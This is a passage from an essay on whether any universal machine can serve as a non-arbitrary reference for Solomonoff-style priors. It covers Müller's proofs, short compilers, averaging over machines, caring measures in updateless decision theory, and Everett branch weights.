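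A good way to single out one machine must not rely on a machine we have already chosen, and it must be precise enough for its use. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) quotes a 1977 passage in which Levin discusses precision. Kolmogorov had hoped that reasonable machines would agree to within a few hundred bits. Levin pointed out that complexity often appears in an exponent, as in the weight 2^(−K(x)), so in practice the disagreement should be no more than tens of bits. Ideally it would be a few bits, but Levin thought this would require a very explicit idea of what "natural" means.

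### A random walk over machines

Müller tried to rank machines by how easily other machines can emulate them. The altered machine with a million random bits built in can easily emulate a normal machine, but is very hard for a normal machine to emulate. If unnatural machines are generally this hard to emulate, a machine that reads random bits should seldom end up emulating one.

After a universal machine C reads a 1, it treats the rest of its input exactly as some machine D would, so C(1y) = D(y) for every y. Reading the 1 therefore amounts to moving from C to D. At least one of the two machines that C can reach by reading a 0 or a 1 is also universal. Müller's walk visits only universal machines. If both bits lead to a universal machine, a fair coin decides between them, and if only one bit does, the walk follows that bit.

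The hope was that each machine would end up with a fixed long-run share of the walk, whatever the starting point. Search engines have ranked web pages in a similar way, by how often someone who clicked on links at random would visit each page. The shares would satisfy

μ(U) = Σ μ(V)·P(V → U), summed over all universal machines V,

where P(V → U) is the chance that the walk moves from V to U in one step. A set of shares with this property is a stationary distribution. We could then give each string s its average weight over all machines, Σ μ(U)·m_U(s), and nobody would have to choose a machine.

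Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. The proof builds a chain of machines, M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, from an ordinary universal machine U. Each machine Mᵢ reads i bits, and from then on it behaves like U if all of them are 0 and like Mᵢ₊₁ otherwise. Every machine in the chain is universal, because Mᵢ behaves like U after reading i zeros.

| Machine reached | Chance that a walk from M₁ gets there without leaving the chain |
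|---|---|
| M₂ | 0.5 |
| M₃ | 0.375 |
| M₄ | 0.328 |
| M₆ | 0.298 |
| M₁₁ | 0.289 |

The chance of leaving halves with each new machine, so the chance of staying never falls to zero. It approaches

1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × 15/16 × … ≈ 0.2888.

A walk that starts at M₁ therefore has a probability of at least 0.288 of following the chain forever without returning. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, it can escape in this way from any starting machine. It visits each machine only finitely many times, so each machine's long-run share of the visits is zero. Müller compares the chain to a computer virus because each machine in it mostly emulates a slightly altered copy of itself.

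Restricting the set of machines can exclude such chains, as an example from Müller shows. Choose a string u of, say, ten bits and a universal machine U, and alter every machine so that whenever u appears in its input, it resets and behaves like U. Wherever the walk is, it has at least a 1/1,024 chance of resetting within the next ten bits. It therefore keeps returning to a copy of U, and the machines have well-defined long-run shares even though there are infinitely many of them. But we designed the walk to return there, and we could have chosen a U with a novel built in.

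Even where the shares exist, they may not rank machines as Müller intended. For any two machines C and D in such a set, Müller proves that

2^(−k) ≤ μ(D)/μ(C) ≤ 2^(k'),

where k is the length of the shortest prefix that makes C emulate D, and k' is the length for the opposite direction. Let C be the normal machine and D the one with a million random bits built in, and suppose that a set contains both. Then k is about a million and k' is 1. The inequality allows the altered machine to have almost no share, but it also allows it to have twice the share of the normal one.

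### Renaming the outputs

Müller's second proof starts from a symmetry. Flipping every output bit of a universal machine, so that it prints 01000 where it used to print 10111, gives another universal machine. If we flip the outputs of all machines, the same prefixes still turn each machine into the same neighbours, so the walk is unchanged. A machine and its flipped version must therefore have equal shares, and 10111 and 01000 must have equal weights. This seems desirable, since nothing about the two strings suggests that one should weigh more.

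But the set of all universal machines has far more symmetries than this one. Renaming the outputs of any universal machine gives another universal machine, as long as a program can carry out and reverse the renaming. For any two strings, some such renaming takes one to the other, so all strings would need the same weight, which is impossible with infinitely many strings.

A restricted set avoids this contradiction only if some renamings turn machines in the set into machines outside it. Müller shows that each of those renamings produces a second set in which the shares also exist and every string's new name has the weight its old name had in the first set. The theory gives no reason to prefer the first set to the second, so there can be no unique natural set of machines.

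Müller illustrates this with a box of gas. To measure the complexity of an arrangement of particles, we must write it down as a string. We could list the positions and then the velocities, or the velocities first, and we could use various number formats. Any two such codes differ by a renaming. Even if everyone agreed on the complexity of strings, we would still have to choose a code before we could measure the complexity of the gas.

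Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the machine-dependent constants must fail, including attempts that don't involve random walks. The theorems cover only the random walk. Müller argues for the general conclusion without proving it, and introduces it at the end with "we think". The argument is right that no weighting can treat all strings alike, so any rule that selects a single weighting must favour some strings over others. But Müller has not proved that a rule could never have a good reason to do this. One possible reason is that flipping every bit looks like only a change of notation, whereas exchanging a million zeros for a million random bits seems to turn an orderly world into a disorderly one.

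A rule that accepts only renamings that a short program can carry out would limit the change in a string's complexity to little more than the length of that program. But this rule already presupposes a choice of machine, because whether a program is short depends on the machine. McQueen and Müller avoid the need for a rule by accepting only claims that hold on every machine. Renaming remains a serious problem for an agent that weighs two particular worlds, because a renaming that exchanges the strings for those worlds reverses the odds between them.

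### Machines with short compilers

A more modest proposal, made in connection with AIXI, is to accept only machines with short compilers to and from a chosen reference machine. This keeps the bounds on forecasting errors low, but we still have to choose the reference machine. We could equally well choose one with *Moby-Dick* built in, and by that standard ordinary programming languages would be strange.

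Perhaps we don't need a starting point. Real programming languages form a large group whose members can emulate one another with fairly short programs, and we might take membership of such a group as a sign that a machine is natural. But if every language had the same million random bits in its standard library, and a short command for reading them, the languages could still emulate one another with equally short programs, and the random string would have a short program in all of them.

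The one difference would be that the languages with the library could emulate ours with few extra bits, while ours would need a million extra bits to emulate them. Müller's walk was meant to exploit this difference. We can't use it directly by choosing the machine that is easiest to emulate from every other machine, because no such machine exists. For any universal machine U and any number k, there is another universal machine on which every program begins with k extra bits, so emulating U on that machine takes at least k bits.

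Compilers between ordinary languages aren't very short either. Bauwens and colleagues recall that in the days of 8-bit computers, an interpreter for a language such as Pascal could fit into a few kilobytes. They take this as a rough sign that the constants are between 10,000 and 100,000 bits, well above Kolmogorov's figure of hundreds of bits and Levin's of tens. A constant of 10,000 bits matters little to a forecaster with billions of observations, but when an agent compares two worlds, constants of that size in both directions can shift the odds by a factor of up to 2^20,000. Even a much shorter compiler doesn't make a machine safe for AIXI, since some of the machines that are bad for AIXI can emulate the ordinary machine with only a few bits.

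### The smallest machine

We could instead choose the simplest machine, if we knew how to measure simplicity. People often measure it by counting a Turing machine's internal states and the symbols it can write. One universal machine has 22 states and two symbols. Claude Shannon showed in 1956 that two states are enough if the machine may use more symbols. Stephen Wolfram's machine has two states and three symbols, but the proof that it is universal requires an endless, non-repeating pattern on the tape before it starts. The definition used here allows only a finite prefix, so this proof doesn't show that the machine meets it.

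These counts also don't measure program length, which the weights depend on, and a machine with very few states may need long, awkward programs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) suggests looking instead at the code a universal machine uses for descriptions of other machines. A universal machine only has to reproduce what the described machine would do, so two universal machines that use the same code give the same output on every input, and all complexities agree. Choosing a reference machine is therefore equivalent to choosing a code, and the treatise argues that a code is easier to defend as intuitively natural than a machine is.

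This lets us ignore how the machine works inside. But a code also fixes the prior weights of hypotheses. To show that a code is natural, we would have to show that its weights are reasonable, and simple codes can assign different weights to the same hypotheses.

John Tromp has worked with two very small languages. In the lambda calculus, every expression is a variable, a function or the application of one function to another. Combinatory logic has no variables, and builds everything by applying two basic functions, S and K, to each other. Tromp compressed a universal machine in combinatory logic to only 425 bits. Both languages have simple binary codes, but they rank even very simple functions differently:

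| Function | Bits in binary lambda calculus | Bits in binary combinatory logic |
|---|---|---|
| return the input unchanged | 4 | 8 |
| take two inputs and return the first | 7 | 2 |

The second function is K itself, which combinatory logic encodes in two bits, but the first has to be built out of three basic functions. Neither ranking is wrong. *Universal Induction with Varying Sets of Combinators* (2013) notes that when the reference machine is an advanced programming language, the choice of its details is usually "very loosely grounded", and concludes that the choice matters even for induction with very short programs.

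A small language leaves little room for hidden texts and allows exact calculations. Tromp proved, for example, that the complexity of a pair of strings is at most 1,876 bits more than the complexity of the first string plus that of the second given the shortest program for the first. These advantages make a small language a reasonable standard for prediction, but we have no reason to think that the language with the shortest description of itself should determine the weights of worlds. If we measure a machine's simplicity by the length of the prefix needed to emulate it, every machine is the simplest by its own standard, because it needs no prefix to emulate itself.

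### Proofs and physics

*Simplicity via Provability for Universal Prefix-free Turing Machines* (2009) proposes criteria based on how much a formal system, such as Peano arithmetic or standard set theory, can prove about a machine, rather than on counts of states or bits. This could matter to an agent that relies on proofs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes a machine that works like an ordinary one while searching for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic, and would start giving false outputs if it found one. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, this never happens, so the two machines give every world the same weight.

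But Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that the second machine will always behave properly. AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI, runs a policy only if it has a proof that the policy does not overestimate the reward it will earn. On the second machine it never finds such a proof, so it has no policy to run. A provability criterion could exclude this machine but not the *Moby-Dick* machine, which is hardly more difficult to reason about than an ordinary one. The 2009 paper also acknowledges that its criteria depend on the type of encoding.

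*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine. The complexity of a message is then the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it. This removes the abstract machine, but converting volumes to weights requires a unit. If the weight halves with every additional cubic nanometre, a message that needs 110 cubic nanometres has 1/1,024 of the weight of one that needs 100. If it halves with every two cubic nanometres, the fraction is 1/32. Changing the unit rescales the exponent, so no constant factor bounds the resulting change in the weights.

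A physical standard makes some sense for forecasters who live in this universe and can study its laws, but less for an agent that must weigh universes with different laws. It gives extra weight to universes that our physics can compute with little matter. The agent would need to know which universe it was in before it could set its initial weights.

### Asking more of a machine

Bauwens and colleagues consider whether a stricter definition would leave fewer machines to choose from. Kolmogorov required only that a machine be optimal, meaning that the complexities it assigns to strings never exceed those assigned by any other machine by more than a constant. Some optimal machines, such as one that accepts only programs of even length, fail the stricter requirement of universality.

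The extra requirement excludes no complexity function. Take an optimal machine D whose programs need not be self-delimiting. A program that begins with a long enough run of zeros is never the shortest program for anything, because replacing the run with its length would save bits. We can therefore reuse all programs that begin with d zeros, and make them do what a universal machine would do with the remaining bits. If d is large enough, this changes no complexity, and the new machine is universal. Bauwens and colleagues prove a similar result for self-delimiting programs. Universal machines can still differ in odd ways. Without the self-delimiting condition, some give every string an even complexity and others give every string an odd one.

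We could also prefer a machine that makes the constants in important theorems small. Bauwens and colleagues show how to build one from any optimal machine U₀. The new machine first reads a ten-bit code. One code makes it run U₀ on the rest of the input, and others make it perform useful operations, such as exchanging the two members of a pair. The 1,024 possible codes are enough for the hundred or so operations that a mathematician might want. Applying one of these operations raises complexity by at most ten bits, and no string's complexity on the new machine exceeds its complexity on U₀ by more than ten bits.

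Such a machine would help with proofs in combinatorics that require explicit constants. But different proofs need different operations, and the method improves whatever machine we start with. If *Moby-Dick* has a one-bit program on U₀, it has a program of at most 11 bits on the improved machine.

### Averaging over machines

Müller wanted weights for machines that nobody had to choose. If we are willing to choose them, we can average the priors of all universal machines:

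P(x) = Σ h(U)·M_U(x), summed over all universal machines U,

where h(U) is the weight we give to machine U. We saw that such averages give the same class of priors as single machines. The proof in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* shows how to write any universal machine's prior as an average.

Let ξ be the prior that we want to obtain, and let c be any average that gives every universal machine some weight. Since ξ is a mixture of all the semimeasures that a program can approximate from below, c is one of its ingredients. We remove a small part of that ingredient, with weight δ, and rescale what is left to get a new prior ξ'. This is still the prior of some universal machine, so we can include it in an average with any weight we like. Then

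ξ = (1 − δ)·ξ' + δ·c,

which is an average over all universal machines. Even the *Moby-Dick* machine's prior is therefore an average that includes every machine on which the novel needs a very long program. Averaging does nothing to exclude strange priors unless we restrict the weights h(U).

Averaging over machines allows a forecaster to learn which machine to use. Suppose two machines, A and B, start with equal weights, and we observe ten separate sequences from the same source. If A gives each sequence a probability of 2^(−20) and B gives each 2^(−23), A ends up with 2^30 times the weight of B, and the forecasts for the next sequence will come almost entirely from A. Over the whole dataset, the average's total loss exceeds that of any machine U by at most −log₂ h(U) bits, where h(U) is U's starting weight. If the best machine started with a weight of 2^(−100), not knowing in advance which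 machine was best adds at most 100 bits to the forecaster's loss.

This is an advantage in prediction, provided there are many sequences from one source. But an agent that weighs whole worlds has seen only part of one world. If it is updateless, it won't use even that part to revise its weights, so it keeps its initial h(U).

Jean-Paul Delahaye and Hector Zenil proposed a more practical average, which Bauwens and colleagues describe. They take all Turing machines with a given number of states and symbols, run machines chosen from this set at random, and record how often each string comes out. This gives definite numbers for short strings, where the invariance theorem is of little use. But it brings back the question of how to count states and symbols, and there is no obvious reason to give every machine of a given size the same chance.

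### An agreed machine

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* proposes agreeing on one simple machine, which would settle the choice by convention. People would put their background information, including interpreters for any other machines they prefer, into an extra input, q, that programs can read. To use one of those machines, a program would then need only a short pointer to its interpreter.

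The paper supports this with a guarantee that the forecaster's total loss (measured by −log₂ of the probabilities it gave) exceeds a rival's by at most a constant plus the information about the data that the rival's program contains and q does not provide. A program that happened to contain next year's football results could do much better, but nobody can produce such a program from q by a short procedure. The paper proves that a procedure of r bits, even one that uses random numbers, adds on average at most about r bits of information about the data. The case for the agreed machine is therefore that nobody with the same information could predict much better, and it doesn't require the machine to be the correct one.

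The guarantee depends on this way of measuring loss, which lets a forecaster hedge by giving both possibilities some probability. If the forecaster instead had to guess each bit outright and always picked the more probable one, there is an uncomputable sequence on which every guess would be wrong. On the same sequence, one of two simple strategies, always guessing 0 or always guessing 1, would be right at least half the time. The paper acknowledges that many real situations require committing to a specific action, and expresses hope for a more general bound.

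An updateless agent also has to decide what to put into q. If it includes its own observations, worlds that resemble what it has seen become easier to describe and gain weight, which means the agent is updating. If it leaves them out, it has only the agreed machine, and its only reason to accept that machine's odds between two worlds is that other people use the machine.

Bauwens and colleagues discuss a case where a convention would have to be very precise. Suppose a court wants to know whether somebody faked a record of 1,000 coin tosses. A fair coin gives every record the same probability, 2^(−1,000), but a record with a short description is more suspicious. If its complexity is 970 bits, 30 less than its length, it counts against a fair coin about as strongly as an event with a probability of 2^(−30), or about one in a billion. The evidence disappears on a machine that needs 30 more bits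 to print the same record. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of basing a legal standard on any specific complexity function. They mention large language models as a possible source of such probabilities, but people would then have to agree on a model and its training data.

### Worlds made of things

One reply to Dai is that we should reject the question, because it is a mistake to identify possible worlds with programs for a universal machine. Common sense and physics both describe a world as a collection of things that have states and affect one another. A world of billiard balls, for example, consists of balls with positions and velocities, and we can tell two such worlds apart without mentioning a computer.

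Turing's machine can be a world of this sort. Its objects are the squares of the tape and the head that moves along them, and its physics is the table of rules. A different table gives a different kind of world. Two universal machines that carry out the same computation are still two worlds, just as a chess game with wooden pieces and the same game on a screen involve different objects. No single machine underlies all the worlds, so we don't have to choose one.

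This clarifies what the weights apply to and offers an answer to Müller's argument about renaming. If a string describes things that have their own structure, exchanging an orderly world for a disorderly one changes more than the names, so we may have grounds to reject some renamings.

But we can know what the worlds are without knowing how much weight each should get. Suppose a billiard ball can have any speed up to one metre per second. Spreading the weight evenly over speeds puts half of it below half a metre per second, but spreading it evenly over energies puts only a quarter there, because energy grows with the square of the speed. Physics can sometimes help, since the laws of mechanics preserve one particular measure over positions and momenta as the balls move. A forecaster who already knows those laws could reasonably use that measure.

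The laws of mechanics don't determine how to weigh billiard worlds against tape worlds, or worlds with three balls against worlds with four. Equal weights are again impossible. An obvious way to rank the kinds of world is by the length of their laws, but this requires a language in which to write the laws. The defender of this view admits that listing every way in which things could interact would be very hard, and that worlds without time or without any laws are even harder to include. An agent would need to solve this problem before comparing worlds with different laws, and its choice of machine matters most in those comparisons.

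## Reading the measure as what the agent cares about

If the weights on worlds only express how much an agent cares about each world, they can't be correct or incorrect, and the agent doesn't have to justify its choice of machine any more than its taste in music. Dai has leaned towards this view, with some hesitation, as the best answer to the problem of arbitrary weights. People who look for the correct reference machine assume instead that the weights must be correct about something.

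### Four readings of a weight

*What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* compares four accounts of what it means to give a possible world a weight.

| What exists | What a world's weight means | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| one world | how strongly the agent believes that this world is the real one | which world is real seems arbitrary, and since most possible worlds are lifeless, we would be very lucky to be alive |
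| all worlds | how strongly the agent believes that it is in this world | before any observation there is no reason to favour one world, but the weights can't all be equal |
| all worlds, to different degrees | how real this world is | the degrees seem arbitrary, and we know nothing about the process that sets them |
| all worlds | how much the agent cares about this world | which worlds the agent cares about seems arbitrary |

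A measure read as what the agent cares about is called a caring measure. Arbitrariness appears in every row, but Dai finds it least troubling in the last, because people may be entitled to arbitrary values. However, Dai also notes that this reading adds another hard problem about values, which we may never solve.

Someone who treats the weights as beliefs could reply that we aren't ignorant before our first observation, because evolution has built useful expectations into our genes. Dai answers that we can trust those expectations only if evolution worked roughly like Bayesian updating. Updating has to start from a prior, so we would have to ask where evolution's prior came from.

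The caring reading also suits an updateless agent, whose measure doesn't change in response to evidence. That would be strange for a belief, but we don't usually expect evidence about which world we are in to change how much other worlds matter to us.

Dai (2001) introduced the idea with a bet in *relevance of the real measure*. Universe A has measure 0.9 and universe B has measure 0.1. Their histories are identical until an experiment gives one result in A and another in B. Before the experiment, someone offers you a bet that pays $10 in A and costs you $10 in B. Weighted by measure, the bet is worth $8, so the usual advice is to accept. But if you care only about B, you should refuse. Dai argued that refusing could be rational even if only A really existed, because you could still care about B as a mathematical possibility.

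Dai therefore proposed that all possible universes exist, that there is no objective measure over them, and that each agent supplies its own. A theory of everything would then specify how people should act given the measure they had adopted. For example, a person who adopted the speed prior should act as if large-scale quantum computation were impossible.

### Trading weight for utility

In the updateless formula, the weight of a world and the utilities in it appear only as a product, m(w)·u(w, π). If we multiply the weight by k and divide every utility in that world by k, the product stays the same, and so does the ranking of policies. We can choose a different k for each world. (If the new weights don't add up to one, we can divide them all by their total, which doesn't affect the ranking either.)

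Suppose there are two worlds, S and C. Policy π does good only in S, and policy ρ does good only in C. Three agents evaluate them:

| Agent | Weights of S and C | Utility of π in S | Utility of ρ in C | Value of π | Value of ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 and 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Ben | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Cara | 0.2 and 0.8 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

All three prefer π, and if their other utilities differ by the same factors, they will agree about every other policy too. Nobody could then tell from their choices that Ann gives S four times the weight of C, while Cara gives C four times the weight of S.

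We can use the same trick to exchange one reference machine for another. An agent with machine U and utilities u(w, π) behaves exactly like an agent with machine V and utilities

u(w, π)·m_U(w)/m_V(w).

If both compiler constants are 100 bits, the extra factor lies between 2^(−100) and 2^100. An outside observer therefore can't tell a disagreement about machines from a disagreement about how much an hour of happiness matters in different worlds.

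To separate weight from utility, we need a further assumption about utilities. Suppose that π saves one life in S, ρ saves three lives in C, and a life has the same utility in both worlds. Then only Ann's row is possible. We can also infer her weights from her choices, since she would be indifferent between saving one life in S and saving four in C.

We could instead put the utilities on a common scale by giving the best achievable result in each world a utility of 1. If the best anyone can do is save one life in S and three in C, the same behaviour corresponds to weights of 4/7 for S and 3/7 for C. The ratio between the weights is now 4 to 3 instead of 4 to 1. Both scales are reasonable, and we can't tell from Ann's choices which one is right.

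### Certain that everything exists

In 2004 Dai used this freedom in an exchange with Finney. Dai asked whether someone who thought it possible that every structure in set theory exists would act differently after becoming certain of it. Dai answered that they need not, because they could always adopt a caring measure over the parts of that larger reality that left their behaviour unchanged.

Suppose, for example, that A and B are the only possible universes. You give a probability of 0.5 to A existing alone, 0.25 to B existing alone and 0.25 to both existing. If both exist, you give 0.6 of your care to A and 0.4 to B. In your decisions, A then counts for 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.65 and B for 0.35. A person who is certain that both exist, and who cares about them in the ratio 0.65 to 0.35, will make all the same choices as you.

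Finney understood the idea but had two doubts. First, some philosophical arguments may favour particular measures, in which case we could not choose any measure we like. Second, if the measure is a free choice, Finney could not see why anyone should revise it by the usual rules after an observation.

Updateless decision theory resolves the doubt about revision. The agent does not revise its caring measure, but in ordinary choices it still acts as a Bayesian would after updating. Dai therefore regards updating as an approximation that works in most situations. The other doubt is harder to resolve because it concerns whether any measure is better than the rest.

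### Caring more about simple worlds

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician who works on the theory of agents, developed a similar view in 2014. On this view, no "reality fluid" makes some mathematically possible worlds more real than others. But Garrabrant cares more about worlds with simple laws, finding it more beautiful when interesting lives arise from simple beginnings. This applies even to worlds that nobody will ever simulate. If creatures evolve in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules, Garrabrant hopes that they flourish, but less strongly if the rules take millions of bits to state.

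Garrabrant makes the same decisions as someone who believes simple worlds are more probable. Suppose you can prepare either for the sun to rise tomorrow or for it to vanish. The sun vanishes in some worlds that fit everything you have seen, but those worlds are less simple because their laws need an extra clause. If you care less about them, you will prepare for a sunrise. Garrabrant doubts that anticipating a sunrise involves anything more than this.

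On this view, if one world's laws take 20 fewer bits to describe than another's, the first world counts about a million times as much. Several people objected that a person's suffering matters just as much in a world with complicated laws as in one with simple laws.

Dai suggested a way to care about everyone equally and still favour simple worlds. We feed a universal machine every possible infinite string of bits and divide our care evenly among the strings. A world with a 5-bit program is produced by one string in 32, while a world with a 25-bit program is produced by about one in 34 million. We would then care more about the simple world only because it has more copies. This may be easier to accept than weighting worlds directly, but the number of copies still depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine.

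Dai has also questioned whether care should follow the universal distribution at all. Human values are complicated, and the part that concerns possible worlds need not be as simple as a formula. For instance, a person can decide that a simulated mind on a computer two atoms thick matters no more than one on a thinner computer, regardless of how long their locators are.

On Dai's account, the universal distribution may look reasonable to us merely because a human brain holds a finite amount of information, and so can't distribute its care too differently from some universal prior. More precisely, by the dominance property, if a program of ℓ bits can approximate a caring measure from below, the universal distribution gives every world at least about 2^(−ℓ) times as much weight as that measure does. But if describing a person's care takes a thousand bits, the universal distribution may give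 a world they value only 2^(−1000) of the weight it should have, which would make it a poor guide to their values.

### Worlds where wishes come true

If people may care about any worlds they like, they could care only about the ones where everything goes well. A participant in the discussion of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* called this the "wishful thinking" prior. Infinitely many worlds turn out as you would wish, and the participant saw no reason to spend effort on the ones that are hard to improve. There are also worlds where you get what you want in proportion to how much of your skin you have covered in red paint. The participant asked why simple worlds should deserve more attention than these.

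A homeowner with the wishful prior cares only about worlds where the house never burns down, and so should cancel the fire insurance, because the policy never pays out in those worlds. Caring only about those worlds is different from strongly wanting the house not to burn. Most homeowners keep their insurance because they care about what would happen to their families in the worlds with a fire.

The reply in the discussion was roughly that you don't adopt the wishful prior because it doesn't describe what you care about. Similarly, you don't change your utility function to give every outcome infinite utility, a change you would reject by your present values. A later reply added a test in which a watertight argument convinces you that all possible worlds are real. If you would not then put all your money into lottery tickets, perhaps you already care more about simple worlds.

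This answers the charge that a caring measure lets people believe whatever they find pleasant, since we can't choose our values on a whim. But it gives no grounds for criticizing someone who really does have wishful values. In a single world, such people would tend to do badly and die out. Dai pointed out that if all worlds exist, they do very well in the worlds they care about, where the rest of us do poorly.

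### What will I experience?

Finney had replied to Dai's original bet by saying, "You can't just choose whatever reality you like." On Finney's view, a universe's measure determines how likely you are to have the experiences in it. You could decide to care only about B, but you would still probably find yourself in A, $10 poorer than if you had taken the bet. Finney compared this to someone in a single universe who bets against an outcome with a 90% chance because they care only about the unlikely case. The bet is rational in a certain sense, but the person will usually lose it.

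Finney imagined computer simulations of two inhabited worlds to show that we can't simply choose their measure. Labeling one world 0.9 and the other 0.1 wouldn't affect the lives inside them, but running the first world nine times as often could plausibly make its inhabitants' experiences more likely. Dai answered that the inhabitants wouldn't notice the repetition either, and that it wasn't obvious why anyone should care nine times as much about a world because it had run nine times.

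Dai also rejected the idea that utility should depend only on one's own experiences. If it did, everyone's best plan would be to rerun simulations of their favourite moments. People write wills and set up foundations whose effects they will never see. Dai's later case of the die and the duplicates illustrates a similar point, since the money goes to a family and not to the copies who place the bet.

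Finney and Dai disagree about whether there is a fact about which experience to expect, beyond how much to prepare for each one. Finney assumes such a fact when he says that we are more likely to meet high-measure worlds because "that is what measure means". *Probabilities are not the right concept* takes Dai's side. It describes anticipating an event as spending time thinking about its consequences, which is a bet that the time won't be wasted, and being surprised as losing such a bet.

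That explains how an agent should divide its planning time, but it doesn't fully remove Finney's worry. Most people facing an operation want to know whether it will hurt, even if they have already made every useful preparation, and a caring measure leaves out the answer, if there is one.

### A belief in disguise

Few people would say they care less about someone because the laws of that person's universe take longer to write down. But they might well say they don't expect to meet dragons, which would require more complicated laws. So the preference for simple worlds seems to be an ordinary belief about which worlds are likely, described as a preference.

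Behaviour can't settle this, for the reason we saw with Ann, Ben and Cara, but people can consult their own judgement about a common scale. Suppose a simple world and a complicated world both certainly exist, and you can spare either one person in the simple world or two people in the complicated one an hour of pain. If you would choose the two people, you don't think pain matters less in complicated worlds. If you still ignore complicated worlds in daily life, the most natural explanation is that you don't think you live in one. A defender of the caring reading can insist that there is no such belief and that your answer about the pain is mistaken, but they would then be correcting people's values, which the reading was supposed to describe.

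The origin of the preference also counts against treating it as a basic value. Matolcsi (2026), in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*, regards it as "cheating" to start with a prior under which one cares only about mathematically simple worlds. People who find such a prior attractive have heard about centuries of successful physics, so they have in effect already updated on evidence. Matolcsi asks what they would do if a voice from a burning bush told them that this was the most just of all possible worlds, full of spirits and miracles, and convincingly explained why it contains evil. It would be odd for them to walk away because they had already chosen to care only about simple laws.

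### Other people, and people who build agents

Two agents with different caring measures can cooperate without deciding whose measure is right. Suppose Alice cares about worlds A and B in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1, Bob cares about them in the ratio 0.1 to 0.9, and each controls one unit of resources in each world. Without trading, each gets a total value of 1. If Bob gives Alice his unit in A and Alice gives Bob hers in B, each gets 1.8. The exchange works only if both keep their word, because in A Bob gives up his unit and receives nothing there. An updateless agent can keep this kind of bargain, as it would with Omega in counterfactual mugging.

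Someone who designs an agent for others can't rely on such trades, because they have to give the agent a particular measure. "We are entitled to arbitrary values" is a poor defence when the values will govern what happens to someone else. Dai worried in 2007 that people would program the universal distribution into an AI, which would then be stuck forever with the idea that uncomputable phenomena can't exist. If the weights express care, the designer has to find out how much the people concerned care about each world, and most of them will never have thought about it. Nobody's feelings about possible worlds are precise enough to determine whether the tails world has 64 or 128 times the weight of the heads world, but the right answer when Omega asks for $100 depends on which it is.

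If the weights are values, as the caring reading holds, there is no missing fact about which machine is correct, and nobody has to meet Dai's challenge to show that one machine is uniquely suitable. An agent needn't use program lengths at all. But the free parameter remains in the formula, and changing it still changes what the agent does. The caring reading explains where the parameter's value comes from if the agent has definite preferences about worlds, but otherwise it mostly renames the parameter.

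In *White Rabbit vs. Tegmark*, Finney (2005) quotes Paddy Leahy, another member of the mailing list, who warned that we can get any answer by picking the right measure. Proponents call the universal distribution natural, but Leahy suspected that if our universe were obviously complex, we would be reading papers about "natural" measures that reward complexity. His warning applies whether or not we read the measure as what the agent cares about. To answer it, we would need a reason for the weights that didn't depend on our already liking the result.

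### Branches that come with weights

Some physicists and philosophers think quantum mechanics provides such a reason for a different set of weights. In the Everett interpretation, a quantum measurement splits the world into branches, and every possible outcome happens in some branch. Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch’s Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, argues that a person who believes this and knows the quantum state has nothing to be uncertain about before the measurement. The person will have several successors who see different outcomes, and has to decide how to balance their interests. Greaves reads the probabilities of quantum mechanics as how much a rational person cares about each future branch.

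In Greaves's example, you must decide whether to sign a form before an experiment measures the spin of a particle. If you sign, your successor in the spin-up branch has to eat olives, which you hate, and your successor in the spin-down branch gets chocolate. If you don't sign, neither gets anything. Assuming the chocolate is as good for you as the olives are bad, you should sign if you care more about the spin-down successor.

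Many-worlds quantum mechanics, unlike a bare list of programs, contains an obvious candidate for the weights. Each branch has an amplitude, a complex number, and the branch's weight is the square of the amplitude's magnitude. Under the Born rule, experimenters should use these weights as probabilities. David Deutsch and David Wallace tried to prove that a rational agent who believes in branching must do so.

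Deutsch and Wallace's argument starts with branches of equal weight, which the agent must care about equally. Suppose a measurement has two outcomes, x and y, with weights 1/3 and 2/3. Instead of measuring the system directly, we can first connect it to a second system so that the measurement produces three branches of equal weight, one with outcome x and two with outcome y. The agent must care equally about all three, so it gives 1/3 of its concern to x and 2/3 to y. Deutsch and Wallace also assume that the agent doesn't mind which apparatus carries out a given measurement, which Wallace calls Measurement Neutrality, so the agent must use 1/3 and 2/3 for the direct measurement too.

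Greaves points out that this last step can be disputed if the weights express care. Suppose you care equally about each of your successors. The direct measurement seems to produce one successor who sees x and one who sees y, while the indirect one produces one who sees x and two who see y. You would then have a reason to mind which apparatus the experimenter uses, and insisting that you shouldn't mind would beg the question.

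This egalitarian view fails because the number of branches has no definite value. Branches are approximate patterns in the quantum state, and we can describe them more or less finely. A finer description may multiply the number of branches in which the detector shows x, but it leaves their total weight unchanged. Greaves found no sensible general rule that disagrees with the Born rule and leads to the same choices under all these descriptions. A person could still have consistent but arbitrary preferences. Greaves therefore thinks we may have to accept the Born rule as a basic principle of rational action, supported by the lack of good alternatives rather than by a proof.

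Wallace (2005), in *Three kinds of branching universe*, shows how much this depends on the details of the physics. (The paper is unpublished, and Wallace warns readers not to assume that he still endorses it.) In the simplest model, branches have no weights, and plausible principles require an agent to treat the results of each split equally. Suppose a coin toss splits the world into heads and tails, and a second toss then splits only the heads branch. The agent must value heads at 1/2. If a single split produced the same three final branches, the agent would have to value heads at 2/3. But once all traces of the tosses have disappeared, a bet on heads leads to the same final situation in both cases, so the agent ought to value the two bets equally. No course of action satisfies all of these principles.

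The contradiction disappears if we give each branch a weight equal to the total weight of the branches it splits into. But then it is unclear why anyone should care about the weights. Wallace imagines a detector that displays the weight of the branch you are in. The reading would make no difference to your hopes, your relationships or your bank balance. Wallace thinks this problem does not arise in quantum mechanics, because its branches have no finest description. Events such as "the coin landed heads" have weights, but there is no weight of *your* branch for a detector to display.

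### Nothing similar for programs

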